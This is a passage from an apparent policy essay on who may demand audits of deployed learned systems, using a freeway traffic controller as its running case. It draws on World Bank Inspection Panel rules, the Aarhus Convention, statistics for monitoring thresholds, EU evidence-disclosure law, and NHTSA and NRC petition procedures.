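A recognised representative must give the Panel written evidence of authority to act for the affected people, but does not have to prove personal harm. The representative must also be local, unless the requesters cannot find anyone suitable nearby and the board agrees to an outsider. Accountability Counsel (2022) criticised the previous rules for limiting requesters' choice of representative. The Chiquitano leaders named two local organisations to represent them and used the US-based Bank Information Center only for support and advice.

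Written authority is harder to check when people disagree about who the leaders are. In two of the four Bolivian municipalities, rival groups claimed to be the elected leadership. The Panel offered to meet both groups but heard from only one, which supported the road. That group's members expected cheaper transport and more trade, and denied that newcomers were a problem.

Since any two affected people could file a request, the Panel didn't have to rule on who the real leaders were. Under a rule that required a recognised leader, someone would have had to choose between the factions, and a road agency has a reason to recognise the faction that wants the road. The Bolivian road agency and the Bank's management both said the split had already delayed the plan that was supposed to protect the Chiquitanos.

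Recognition is a better test where an outside rule determines who is recognised, as it often does for unions and safety representatives at work. Without such a rule, the test excludes people who have no organisation or are a minority within one, and it admits leaders whose members no longer support them.

### Organisations with a purpose: the Aarhus Convention

An organisation can also hold a right because of its purpose, without a mandate from anyone affected. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information, public participation and access to justice, gives rights to "the public concerned", meaning people whom an environmental decision affects or is likely to affect, or who have an interest in it. Organisations that promote environmental protection and meet any requirements under national law automatically count as having an interest, even if they don't represent an injured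 resident.

According to *Pulling the Trigger*, a study of these organisations' standing (their right to bring a case), Article 9(2) lets them challenge the substance and procedure of permit decisions on activities that may have a significant environmental impact. Article 9(3) lets members of the public challenge acts or omissions, by companies as well as authorities, that break national environmental law. Article 9(4) requires the procedures for these challenges to be fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive.

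The phrase about national law let governments set strict requirements, and Sweden allowed an association to appeal only if it had at least 2,000 members. According to Landmark Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, the city of Stockholm had contracted with a company to build a tunnel for electricity cables through northern Djurgården. A local association had worked on environmental questions in the area for 25 years, but it had only about 300 members, and a Swedish appeal court refused to hear it. Sweden's Supreme Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which found in October 2009 that the Swedish rule was incompatible with EU law. The legal scholar Scholten points out that the court reached this decision although both the treaty and the EU directive expressly allow national requirements.

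A membership count is some evidence that an association exists in more than name. But a high membership threshold favours national organisations over the people who know the site, which matters because a controller's side effects are often local.

The same court later considered a case under the EU's regulation on vehicle emissions, in which a German court had doubted that an environmental organisation had standing. ClientEarth's *The Court of Justice confirms environmental NGOs can challenge all violations* reports that national criteria can't exclude environmental organisations as a category. ClientEarth brings environmental lawsuits itself and welcomes the ruling, but it describes the ruling as confirming an earlier case.

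These provisions entitle organisations to a review of whether a decision was lawful, which is less than an audit. The United States is not a party to the treaty, so nobody at the freeway exit could rely on it. Even in Europe, an organisation could have standing but no legal claim, because retraining a traffic controller might not involve a permit, and sending trucks down streets where trucks are legal might not break any environmental law.

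A purpose test also depends on which purposes count. An environmental test would exclude a truckers' association, and a requirement for a long record would exclude a group that neighbours formed last month because of the noise. A well-established clean-air group would pass both, although it might welcome diesel drivers being discouraged from using the exit. A public body could instead vet applicants individually, as happens under EU platform law with the researchers and "trusted flaggers" discussed in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024). Gilbert and colleagues intended civil society organisations to be one of three main audiences for Reward Reports, but that doesn't entitle these organisations to demand anything.

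### Public bodies

A city council or transit agency has the least to prove, only that the rule covers it and that it made a valid decision to act. It usually has staff who can read a changelog, and it will probably still exist when the audit is finished. The World Bank's rules include a similar route. A single board member may ask the Panel to investigate serious alleged violations, and the whole board can order an investigation at any time.

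The drawback of giving public bodies this right is that they also want other things from the operator. A council negotiating with Caltrans over a bridge may drop a complaint about trucks. Councils also depend on local voters, who seldom include long-distance drivers. And a council may use the right mainly to push traffic back into the next town, which is a poor motive even if the audit is sound.

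### Hard cases

Some groups exist only because of what the controller does. In the freeway scenario, people who drove slow-accelerating vehicles through the Telegraph Avenue exit had no particular reason to meet before January 2021. The controller then gave them a common grievance, but a list of groups written in advance would have left them out. The two-person test handles this fairly well because the common interest can arise after the system starts running. The group may also disappear if engineers retrain the policy and it starts delaying motorcycles instead. The original drivers are then no longer affected, and the motorcyclists have to start a new request. A sensible rule would let the first request continue as long as the complaint concerns the same system.

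Other people never learn they are affected. A driver who loses four minutes at an exit blames the traffic. In Bolivia, where the harm was much more visible, none of the communities the Panel visited knew about the project's own complaints procedure. Some had once had a complaints box. The Panel's team found one whose lock had been broken for more than a year, and residents didn't want to use it. Publishing delays by place and type of vehicle would help, but people who don't suspect a problem rarely read the figures.

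Someone who is not personally affected therefore needs to be able to act. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the World Bank Group's private-sector lending, can open a case on its own initiative, but the Inspection Panel can't. Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* calls the Panel's lack of this power "a significant gap" and gives another reason for granting it, that people may be too frightened to complain.

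A harm can also be too small for any one person to pursue. If a controller delayed each of the 160,000 vehicles on Interstate 24 by an extra 30 seconds a day, the total would exceed 1,300 hours daily, but few drivers would complain. Legal tests can add to the difficulty by requiring claimants to show that they are affected differently from other people. People who wanted to challenge an EU climate package in the EU's own courts had to show that it concerned them individually. Francis Taylor Building's *CJEU case law recent important environmental law cases post Brexit*, a summary by another London barristers' chambers, recounts how they lost on that point without a ruling on whether the targets were too weak. Under such a test, the more widely a harm spreads, the harder it is for anyone to qualify. Organisations and public bodies are the natural holders of the right in these cases because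 they can add up losses that are too small for individuals to track.

Rival groups are less of an obstacle than they seem, at least when they demand only an audit. In 2004, an association acting for 118 people, mostly small shopkeepers, complained to the World Bank's Inspection Panel about a transport project in Mumbai that was expected to resettle about 77,000 people. Two months later, three other organisations complained on behalf of about 350 residents. Both groups faced relocation to the same district. The shopkeepers objected that it was nearly 15 kilometres from their customers, and the residents objected that it was close to a vast rubbish dump. The Panel handled the two requests together to save effort but set out each group's claims separately, according to its *Report and Recommendation On Requests for Inspection*. In March 2006 the Bank suspended funding for two parts of the project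 over concerns about resettlement, according to its *Management Report on Status of Implementation of the Action Plan*.

The Mumbai groups wanted different things but weren't enemies. Diesel drivers and Emeryville homeowners would be closer to being enemies, since the drivers want the trucks to get through and the homeowners want them gone. But both would gain from knowing how many trucks had moved and why. Their conflict becomes serious only when someone has to choose a remedy, so it is a poor reason for refusing to investigate. Holders of the right shouldn't have to be neutral either. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) counts as third-party auditors only those who have no contract with the developer, which is a reasonable condition for whoever conducts the audit. Requiring similar detachment from those who request one would exclude the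 people with most at stake.

### A fixed list or an open test

Naming the holders in advance in a fixed list prevents disputes about standing. It also suits the strongest rights, which need narrowly defined holders. The named bodies can budget for an analyst and ask for data regularly. The phrase "defined stakeholder group" in the Reward Reports template seems to imply such a list.

People write the list of groups when they know least about the controller's effects. At the freeway exit, they left out the city that suffered most. Lists also tend to include the organisations that were already involved. An open test, such as "any two people whom the controller has harmed or is likely to harm", can cover groups that nobody foresaw.

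But someone has to apply an open test. The Inspection Panel decides eligibility independently of management's views, and it can send a team to look. If Caltrans decided itself which complainants were affected, it could turn Emeryville away by repeating that the trucks had nothing to do with the controller. A small city could hardly afford a panel like this for one set of signals, but a state might run one for all its traffic systems.

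The two approaches can also be combined. A short list of public bodies could have the power to compel an audit, while any two affected people, or an organisation with a relevant purpose, could require a reasoned answer from someone other than the operator. The list should be open to additions, because a group that has presented a good case twice probably belongs on it.

### Five claimants at the freeway exit

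If anyone at all could make a demand, all five claimants below would qualify. The other five tests separate them.

| Claimant | Exposed by area or role | Two affected people | Recognised representative | Organisation with a purpose | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City departments | No, unless their own vehicles use the exit | No | Only if the law lets them speak for residents | No, since they are part of government | Yes for Oakland and Berkeley; Emeryville only if the rule reaches beyond the exit |
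| Diesel drivers | Yes, but those who have already changed route may fail a test of current use | Yes, once two of them suspect the controller | Some, through a union or trade association | Only if commercial purposes count | No obvious one |
| Nearby homeowners | Yes near the exit; perhaps not in Emeryville | Yes | Yes, through a residents' association, which may not speak for tenants | Yes, if a local environmental group takes up the case | Yes, through their council |
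| Bus passengers | Yes, with a fare record | Yes, if they can show that the delay is material | Only if a riders' group exists | Yes, if transport campaigns count | Yes, if the list includes the transit agency |
| Pedestrians without housing | No, if the rule requires an address | Yes on paper | Rarely | Yes, if a homelessness charity counts | Doubtful, because the city may also be trying to move them on |

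The homeowners have the strongest claim and are also the most likely to have a lawyer as a neighbor. The World Bank measures harm against what would have happened without the project, so bus passengers whose buses did not speed up when the cars did would have no grounds for complaint under its rules, however unfair the result.

Pedestrians without housing would have the most trouble using the right, although the freeway report lists them among the people the controller might serve unequally. They could meet the two-person test in principle, but they would still have to submit a written request and remain reachable for months. A shelter could do both for them if the rule accepted it as a representative. Its clients' names could stay confidential, as they can at the Inspection Panel, as long as someone independent checked that at least two of them existed and had agreed.

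## Triggers and grounds: what must happen or be shown

A shelter acting for people who sleep near the exit would still need to know when it could demand an audit (the trigger) and what it had to show (the grounds). One can exist without the other. A yearly audit starts on a set date and needs no justification, but a letter about trucks may not lead to an audit unless the writer can support it.

### Six kinds of trigger

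| Trigger | Example at the freeway exit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date | An audit every January | Harm that begins in February can continue for eleven months |
| A serious event | A fatal crash in the controlled section | Slow or scattered harm never produces one |
| A metric past its threshold | Diesel throughput down by a fifth | Someone must choose the metric and the limit beforehand |
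| A material change | A retrained policy, or a second exit | Traffic can change while the software stays the same |
| A mismatch between documentation and behaviour | A changelog dates a fault to April, but the logs show it in February | Outsiders can't spot it without the operator's data |
| A demand | A letter from two Emeryville residents | Somebody has to notice the problem and have time to write |

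If an audit is due every January, the operator can't dispute the trigger, but the date has no connection with the harm. A crash is almost as hard to dispute, and US regulators already require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. But the harm from trucks on a residential street never takes the form of a single event like a crash, so a trigger based on such events would miss it.

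The term "material change" needs a careful definition. Caltrans agreed to retrain the freeway controller every six weeks, so a rule that treated all retraining as material would trigger eight or nine audits a year. Several of the I-24 releases only added data feeds. A narrower rule could cover changes to the reward function, the safeguards or the area controlled. For routine retraining, engineers could run the old and new policies on the same recorded traffic and call an auditor only if their outputs often differed.

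Outsiders can deliberately trigger an audit only by demanding one. Whether they need to depends on how much the operator's own monitoring would detect.

### What automatic monitoring picks up

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. Setting thresholds is part of the first stage, so somebody has to decide what counts as abnormal before anything goes wrong. Practitioners find this hard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects views from three workshops that a US standards agency held in 2025. Participants asked for agreed baselines and for limits on how far a system may stray from them. One complaint was that nobody knew the plan for responding to an anomaly. The workshops dealt mainly with generative AI,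 but the same questions apply to a traffic controller.

The freeway report does have a baseline, which is the average condition of traffic around the exit before the controller was deployed. That is sensible for judging the road as a whole but, like the reward, it can hide a loss for trucks.

*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports that a software release or a shift in load can degrade a learned policy in connected vehicles "without any explicit signal of failure". The designers of its monitoring system combine three statistical tests and deliberately accept a short delay in exchange for fewer false alarms, which for them mean throwing away useful training data. That trade-off suits an engineer maintaining a model, but a resident kept awake by trucks would probably choose a different one, so a public audit trigger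 shouldn't simply copy the engineer's setting.

Gradual change is especially hard to detect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such detectors, includes a fault that builds up over 200 steps, as when a joint slowly stiffens. At first the system's behaviour looks almost the same as normal, and detectors that look for single odd readings find nothing. Methods that add up small deviations do better, and the best known is CUSUM (cumulative sum). *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses simulated drift to test CUSUM on the gap between groups in how often a model gives a favourable result. At each observation, CUSUM adds any amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11 to a running total, and it raises an alert once the total passes 0.1. A gap that settles at 0.13 adds 0.02 each time, so it triggers the alert at the sixth observation.

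Traffic agencies could run their own test with sensors they already have. Taschin and Tonguz (2025), in *Quantifying Distribution Shift in Traffic Signal Control with Histogram-Based GEH Distance*, count the vehicles making each turning movement in every five-minute interval, then count how many intervals differ substantially between two traffic patterns. They prepared controllers for each of 20 simulated patterns at one junction and tried every controller on all 20. Journeys took longer the further traffic departed from the pattern a controller had been prepared for. This link was generally stronger for the learned controller than for a conventional one, so agencies have good reason to watch traffic counts around learned controllers in particular.

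The measure is coarse, though. Each simulated hour had 4,000 vehicles across 12 movements, an average of about 28 per movement every five minutes. Under the paper's formula, a count of 28 would have to reach 80 before it registered as different. The formula also treats trucks and cars alike, so a few dozen trucks a day could leave the exit for Emeryville without affecting the result.

### A threshold in numbers

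An illustrative example with invented figures shows what a threshold can and can't do. Suppose the area around a controller normally has three reportable incidents in each six-week period, and seven or more in one period start an audit. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of exactly k of them in a period is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 3, the chance of seven or more in a period is about 3.4%. This is the false-alarm rate, the chance that an audit starts when nothing has changed. A year has about 8.7 periods, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 26%. If the risk doubles, λ becomes 6 and the chance of reaching seven in a period is 39%.

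If a group such as motorcyclists suffers 5% of the incidents, its expected number is 0.15 per period, so officials might set a separate trigger at two.

| | Everyone | The small group |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents expected in six weeks | 3 | 0.15 |
| Incidents that start an audit | 7 | 2 |
| False alarm in a given period | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| At least one false alarm in a year | 26% | 8.5% |
| Doubled risk caught in a given period | 39% | 3.7% |
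| Doubled risk caught within a year | 99% | 28% |

The general trigger works fairly well. It produces about one needless audit every three or four years, and it would almost certainly detect a doubled risk to everyone within a year. For the small group, the motorcyclists, officials would miss a doubled risk in 96 periods out of 100. The general trigger hardly helps them either. If only their risk doubles, the expected total rises from 3 to 3.15, and the chance of reaching seven rises from 3.4% to 4.2%.

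Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the group has too few incidents for officials to learn much from a count. With the trigger at one incident, they would catch the doubling 26% of the time but have a 73% chance of a false alarm each year. If they pooled a full year of incidents and acted on four or more, the false-alarm rate would fall to 4%, but they would still catch the doubling only 26% of the time. If they watched twenty groups of this size, each with a trigger at two, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 83% a year.

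Better statistics can control the false alarms. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe an alarm whose chance of ever going off wrongly stays below a chosen limit, however long it runs. The alarm goes off when a system's average error since deployment, minus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds its error before deployment plus a tolerance. To reduce the number of outcomes that must be checked, a second model predicts most of them, and a small set of true outcomes is used to correct the bias in its predictions.

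However, an average that goes back to the first day reacts slowly to late faults. Suppose the error rate has been 5% for 100 periods and then doubles, with a tolerated rise of two percentage points. Even with perfect data, the average would take another 67 periods to exceed 7%. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025), which develops a related test, concedes that it can offer only limited safety assurances because shifts are unpredictable.

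### Why people should be able to ask as well

Incident counts may leave out near misses and noise, and they don't include details that road users know. A motorcyclist who has nearly crashed at the same merge three times knows the lane, the time of day and what the connected car in front did. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose collecting such accounts from the public and pooling them over time. They argue that individual reports reveal new problems, and that pooling makes the reports useful for deciding what to do.

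The demand gives the auditor a specific place to look, which a threshold on total incidents can't do. Three motorcyclists are as poor a sample as three crashes, so a demand would add little if the only evidence were another count. But with a description of the merge, an engineer can run the policy a thousand times with simulated motorcycles in that lane, or search the logs for every occasion when one was there, without waiting for more crashes.

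Thresholds have the advantage of protecting people who never complain, since even a driver who doesn't know that a controller exists contributes to the count. So it makes sense to have both, with thresholds for common harms and demands for harms that are rare, local or not covered by the metrics.

### Five possible grounds

A suspected breach of a rule is the easiest ground to judge. The requester names the rule and the facts that suggest a breach, and the auditor can check them. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) build their whole method on this in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. Their audits test a system against public criteria precise enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each, such as those they derive from New York City's law on bias in hiring software. This ground requires a rule, however, and the detour through Emeryville may not have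 broken one.

Evidence of harm covers such cases. Emeryville's residents could have offered a noise diary or a count of trucks seen from a bedroom window. Either would show that something was wrong on the street, but not that software at an exit had caused it.

Unequal effects are a different ground, because a system can harm a group disproportionately while its overall record improves. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out how complaints alone could support such a claim. They compare a group's share of the complaints with its share of the people using the system. Suppose trucks make up 5% of the vehicles at the exit but 20% of the complaints, four times their share. Truck drivers may just be quicker to complain. If, for the same amount of harm, they complain at most twice as often as the average driver, then they suffer harm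 at no less than twice the average rate:

relative harm ≥ over-representation in complaints ÷ greatest plausible readiness to complain = 4 ÷ 2 = 2

The inference holds only once there are enough complaints to rule out chance, so the method includes a statistical test that officials can repeat after every new report. Dai and colleagues ran the test on past American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, on dates from February 22 to April 20, 2021, depending on the version of the test and how strict it was. This is encouraging, though the researchers already knew which illness to look for.

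The method would work less well for some claimants at the exit. When two groups are equally over-represented, the test tends to find the larger one first, so small groups wait longest here too. The test also requires knowing how many people in each group the system affects. Caltrans could count the trucks at the exit, but that count would miss Emeryville residents who never drive there. For them, officials would have to compare complaints by street or neighbourhood instead.

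A requester who relies on an unexplained change has less to prove. They need to show only that something measurable changed, by how much and for how long, and that the operator hasn't explained it. Oakland and Berkeley could have relied on this ground in May, when officials noted that diesel traffic at the exit had fallen significantly and recorded no reason. Traffic changes all the time because of roadworks, holidays and fuel prices, so a rule would need to set a minimum size and duration for the change. But the operator can easily answer a weak request by explaining the change. This seems the most useful ground for learned controllers, because outsiders don't need to know how the policy works to rely on it.

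An audit on a fixed date needs no grounds. A law could also name a few holders of the right, such as a transit agency, and let each demand one audit a year without giving reasons. The cost is predictable, and the agency doesn't have to accuse anyone.

### Proof that only the audit could supply

A requirement to prove cause can defeat the right to demand an audit. Determining whether the controller slowed trucks requires data on speeds, gaps and recommended accelerations, all of which are in the operator's logs. If Emeryville's residents had to prove that the controller sent the trucks their way, they would need the audit's results to obtain the audit. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues reported on called the general problem "information asymmetry in monitoring".

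European courts have faced the same problem in competition law, where a claimant may need evidence to justify a request for evidence. The Portuguese consumer organisation Ius Omnibus wanted documents from Meliá Hotels before suing over prices that discriminated between customers by nationality or place of residence. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies The Standard For Accessing Evidence In Competition Damages Cases* (2026) summarises the EU Court of Justice's ruling of January 29, 2026. A claimant who wants evidence must show that it is "reasonably acceptable" to assume an infringement, harm and a causal link between them, but not that the company is more likely than not to be liable. The court reasoned that the standard for obtaining evidence must be lower than the standard for winning the case.

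Claimants must still give reasons based on the facts reasonably available to them, and national judges may refuse vague or sweeping requests as "fishing expeditions". The European Commission had already found Meliá's conduct illegal, but Ius Omnibus also had to show that harm and causation were plausible. In the case of the exit, residents would need more than proof that Caltrans had kept a poor changelog. A dated count of trucks before and after January, and a map showing that their street is a natural detour, would probably be enough.

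EU product liability law goes further by letting courts penalize defendants who fail to disclose evidence. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person who presents a plausible claim over a defective product can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. Mondaq's *Defective by design* explains that disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and that courts can protect trade secrets without letting a manufacturer use them to avoid disclosure. If the defendant fails to disclose, a court may presume that the product is defective until the defendant proves otherwise. Taylor Wessing's *Product liability directive* warns that nobody yet knows how serious the failure must be for a court to do this. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024).

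Both examples concern lawsuits for damages. An audit should arguably require less evidence, since the operator risks no payout, but it usually costs more than handing over a file. These considerations suggest asking for evidence in stages. A plausible account would be enough to obtain the data, and whether a full audit should follow would depend on what the data showed.

### What a complaint is worth

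How strong the evidence should be depends partly on what an audit costs and what it might save. In another example with invented figures, 5% of 1,000 controllers have a serious fault. Complaints backed by some evidence arise for 60% of the faulty controllers and 10% of the sound ones.

The 50 faulty systems produce 30 complaints and the 950 sound ones produce 95, so 30 of the 125 systems with complaints have a fault. A complaint therefore raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 24%, although about three in four complaints are still about sound systems.

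Let an audit cost $200,000 and a fault cause $2 million of avoidable harm, and let the auditor have a 70% chance of finding the fault and getting it fixed. The expected benefit of an audit is the product of the probability of a fault, the chance of success and the harm:

- without a complaint: 0.05 × 0.7 × $2,000,000 = $70,000
- with a complaint: 0.24 × 0.7 × $2,000,000 = $336,000

An audit of a randomly chosen system loses $130,000 on average, and an audit after a supported complaint gains $136,000. An audit breaks even when the probability of a fault is 14%. On these figures, requiring requesters to show that a fault is more likely than not would block audits whose expected benefits are well above their costs.

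The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the avoidable harm were $1 million instead of $2 million, the benefit of an audit after a complaint would be $168,000, which is less than the audit would cost. A dollar total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Homeless pedestrians have little property to damage and seldom appear in estimates of lost working time, so a regulator who relied on the total alone would do the fewest audits in the poorest places.

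### Frivolous and strategic demands

Operators can reasonably object to a low threshold, since it lets anyone demand an audit, including losing bidders and ticketed drivers. Campaigners who oppose all automated traffic control might file against every installation, and a regulator that receives many weak demands may overlook a strong one.

In the example above, the expected benefit of an audit no longer covers its cost once supported complaints reach about 19% of sound systems. If determined opponents raised that share from 10% to 40%, the probability of a fault after a complaint would fall to 7%, and the expected benefit would fall to about $102,000, half the cost of the audit.

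Making complaints harder to file doesn't necessarily help. If a fee or a long form halves the number of complaints about faulty and sound systems alike, the chance that a complaint concerns a real fault is still 24%, but only 15 faulty systems come to light instead of 30. The burden may also deter the wrong people. Rao and colleagues note that people may not report a problem if doing so is too burdensome, or if they don't know they can. A vendor with a lawyer will still fill in the form. A requirement improves the figures if it is easier to meet when there is a real fault, such as a requirement to give dates, places and a comparison with an earlier period.

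A requester's motive is a poor test of whether an audit is justified. A losing bidder knows the technology and has a strong incentive to look for faults, so its complaint may be better founded than a neighbour's. Requiring requesters to disclose their interests and withholding trade secrets from them would deal with most of the danger from self-interested requests.

A better way to handle frivolous demands is to require more evidence for each further step. A short factual account could oblige the recipient of the demand to give a reasoned answer. A plausible link between the controller and the effect complained of could oblige the recipient to release data. An audit would follow only if the data left the effect unexplained.

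Suppose releasing the records costs $10,000 for each of the 125 complaints, and the records correctly clear 80% of the sound systems but wrongly clear 10% of the faulty ones. That leaves 46 systems to audit, 27 of them faulty. The records and audits together cost about $10.5 million, compared with $25 million for auditing all 125. Missing three faulty systems lowers the expected benefit from $42 million to $37.8 million, but the net gain rises from $17 million to about $27 million.

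These savings depend on requiring the operator to disclose data that outsiders can use. If Caltrans could satisfy a request with monthly totals for all vehicles, no system's records would reveal a fault, even where one existed. The rule should therefore specify in advance the minimum to be disclosed: counts by vehicle type, place and hour; the version of the policy in use; and the dates of any changes. As under the product liability directive, failure to disclose could count against the operator, here by sending the request straight to an audit.

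A rule like the Inspection Panel's, which requires new evidence or circumstances for a repeat request, would stop a campaigner from filing the same complaint every month. Officials could also combine duplicate requests and answer four hundred copies of one letter once. However, a material change to a learned controller should allow a new request, even from someone who has already asked and lost, because an audit of one policy reveals little about its replacement if engineers have since changed the reward function or the safeguards.

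## Petitions open to outsiders: vehicles, nuclear plants and power grids

Three US agencies have decades of experience with the first of those steps, in which an outsider submits facts and an official has to reply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) takes petitions about defective vehicles, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes requests for action against nuclear plants, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) takes complaints about the reliability of the power grid. In each case the outsider petitions the regulator, not the company that makes or runs the machine.

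### Vehicle defects

The U.S. Code's *Petitions by interested persons for standards and enforcement* lets "any interested person" petition for a new vehicle safety standard or for an order about a defect. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for petition*, the petition need only be in English and include a heading with the word "Petition", the facts that the petitioner believes make an order necessary, a brief description of that order, and the petitioner's name and address. Petitioners don't have to prove that they own the vehicle or that it hurt them.

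NHTSA staff then carry out a technical review. Under the agency's rules, NHTSA grants a petition if it finds a "reasonable possibility" of a safety-related defect, according to OpenJurist's *Center for Auto Safety v. H Dole*. It can choose to hold a hearing or investigate before it decides. The statute requires NHTSA to decide within 120 days and to publish its reasons for any refusal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to FindLaw's *Petitions by interested persons for standards and enforcement*. If NHTSA grants the petition, its staff open an investigation into whether the defect exists, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petitions for Rulemaking, Defect, and Noncompliance Orders*. That investigation is the closest the procedure comes to an audit.

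In March 2026 NHTSA refused a petition from Costas Lakafossis to recall every Tesla model produced since 2013 (NHTSA, 2026). The petition did not concern Tesla's automated driving, but its argument resembles exogenous feedback because Lakafossis blamed the cars' design for changing what drivers do. In one-pedal driving, a car slows down when the driver lifts off the accelerator, so drivers seldom use the brake pedal. Lakafossis alleged that differences like this could make drivers more likely to press the accelerator by mistake.

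NHTSA found no evidence of a defect. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency cited the small number of relevant incidents and data showing that the vehicles had responded as intended. The shortage of incidents is a good reason to doubt the petition. The vehicle data are a weaker reason, because they count against faulty electronics, while Lakafossis was making a claim about drivers' habits. A car that accelerates when its driver presses the accelerator by mistake has also responded as intended. The best test of that claim would compare how often people press the wrong pedal in one-pedal cars and in conventional ones.

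The answer took three years, about nine times the legal limit, and the statute sets no penalty for a late answer. EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026) describes a separate case, opened in July 2023, about whether voltage spikes could create false accelerator signals in Teslas. The March decision did not resolve that case.

NHTSA refused a second petition in July 2026. The petitioner had complained that the emergency controls for a mechanical door release were hard to reach and identify, according to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2026). In its closing document, NHTSA says it assessed the petitioner's material, consumer complaints in its own databases, and other information it already had, so a technical review can evidently be done from documents alone. NHTSA concluded that the issues didn't point to a likely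 defect and that a new safety rule would address them better.

Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, explains that a defect investigation could have forced a recall for Tesla owners within months, while a rule usually takes years to write and would apply only to future vehicles. The petition would count as a failure in a tally of outcomes, although the agency has begun work on the subject. A remedy that covered only future systems would do little to help people living beside a learned controller already in use.

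### Nuclear plants

The NRC's procedure is named after section 2.206 of the federal nuclear regulations. The current text, *Requests for action under this subpart* in the eCFR, allows any person to ask the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a plant's license, or to take any other proper action. The request must specify the action and the facts behind it. The director of the responsible NRC office must, "within a reasonable time", either start the proceeding or explain in writing why not. The NRC's commissioners then have 25 days in which they may review a refusal for abuse of discretion on their own initiative, but they will not consider a petitioner's request for review.

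A 2.206 petition must request enforcement-related action. The NRC's *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions* (2019) sends letters that raise a safety concern without such a request to other channels. This may give a resident who only wants a problem investigated an odd incentive to demand a sanction.

In March 2024 San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and two environmental organisations asked the NRC to immediately close Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. They argued that an earthquake could cause a severe accident. Their request went through every stage. The dates below come from the NRC's *Quarterly 10 CFR 2.206 Status Report* (2026), and the goals from Ginsberg (2018), in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*.

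| Step | NRC's goal | Diablo Canyon |
|---|---|---|
| An NRC office receives the petition | None stated | March 14, 2024, ten days after filing |
| A review board gives its first view | None stated | May 15, 2024: the petition does not qualify |
| Petitioners address the board in public | None stated | July 17, 2024 |
| A letter accepts or closes the petition | 90 days from assignment to the office | August 27, 2024 (166 days) |
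| Staff propose a decision for comment | 120 days from the letter | April 10, 2025 (226 days) |
| The director issues the final decision | 45 days after comments close | June 26, 2025 (42 days) |
| The commissioners may step in | 25 days, under the regulation | They declined |

The meeting and the groups' extra material seem to have made a difference, since the board then accepted four concerns from a petition it had been ready to reject. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, volunteered information about those concerns. The groups replied, and the board took up two more concerns. After 16 months the NRC refused everything the groups had asked for. They had a serious exchange with the regulator, but the procedure never gave them an examiner who could choose which of the company's records to see.

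The NRC handles some requests much faster than others. In August 2025 Thomas Saporito asked it to act against distributors of imported shrimp after a warning from the food regulator. The NRC dismissed the request in 33 days because it has no authority over food. Alan Blind made 14 submissions about the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan and later withdrew seven. In August 2026 the oldest of the remaining seven was 14 months old, and Galvin (2026) told him in *Fourth Status Update on the NRC Staff Evaluation* that the board was still considering whether to accept the 2025 submissions for review.

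### How often nuclear petitioners succeed

Ginsberg, then general counsel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gave the NRC figures for every petition from 1975 to early 2018.

| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted at least in part | 95 | 23% |
| Denied, but the NRC took some action on the subject | 51 | 12% |
| Denied | 266 | 65% |
| Total | 412 | 100% |

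The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) is bleaker. It found that none of the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016 had led to an order, the formal command that changes or suspends a license. The two sets of figures measure different things, because the NRC can grant part of a request without issuing an order. Ginsberg fairly objected that an order is the most extreme form of relief and a poor measure of success.

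Her own figure of 35% for petitions followed by some NRC action has a weakness too. She also told the NRC that petitions often duplicate work its staff have already begun, and in those cases the petition may have changed nothing. In a petition about the Palisades nuclear plant, for example, three groups alleged that its owner, Holtec, had misused money set aside for dismantling it. The NRC put the petition on hold while its staff reviewed the spending, and refused it in August 2025 because its inspection and enforcement process had already addressed the issues. Anyone counting successful petitions would have to decide whether to include this one.

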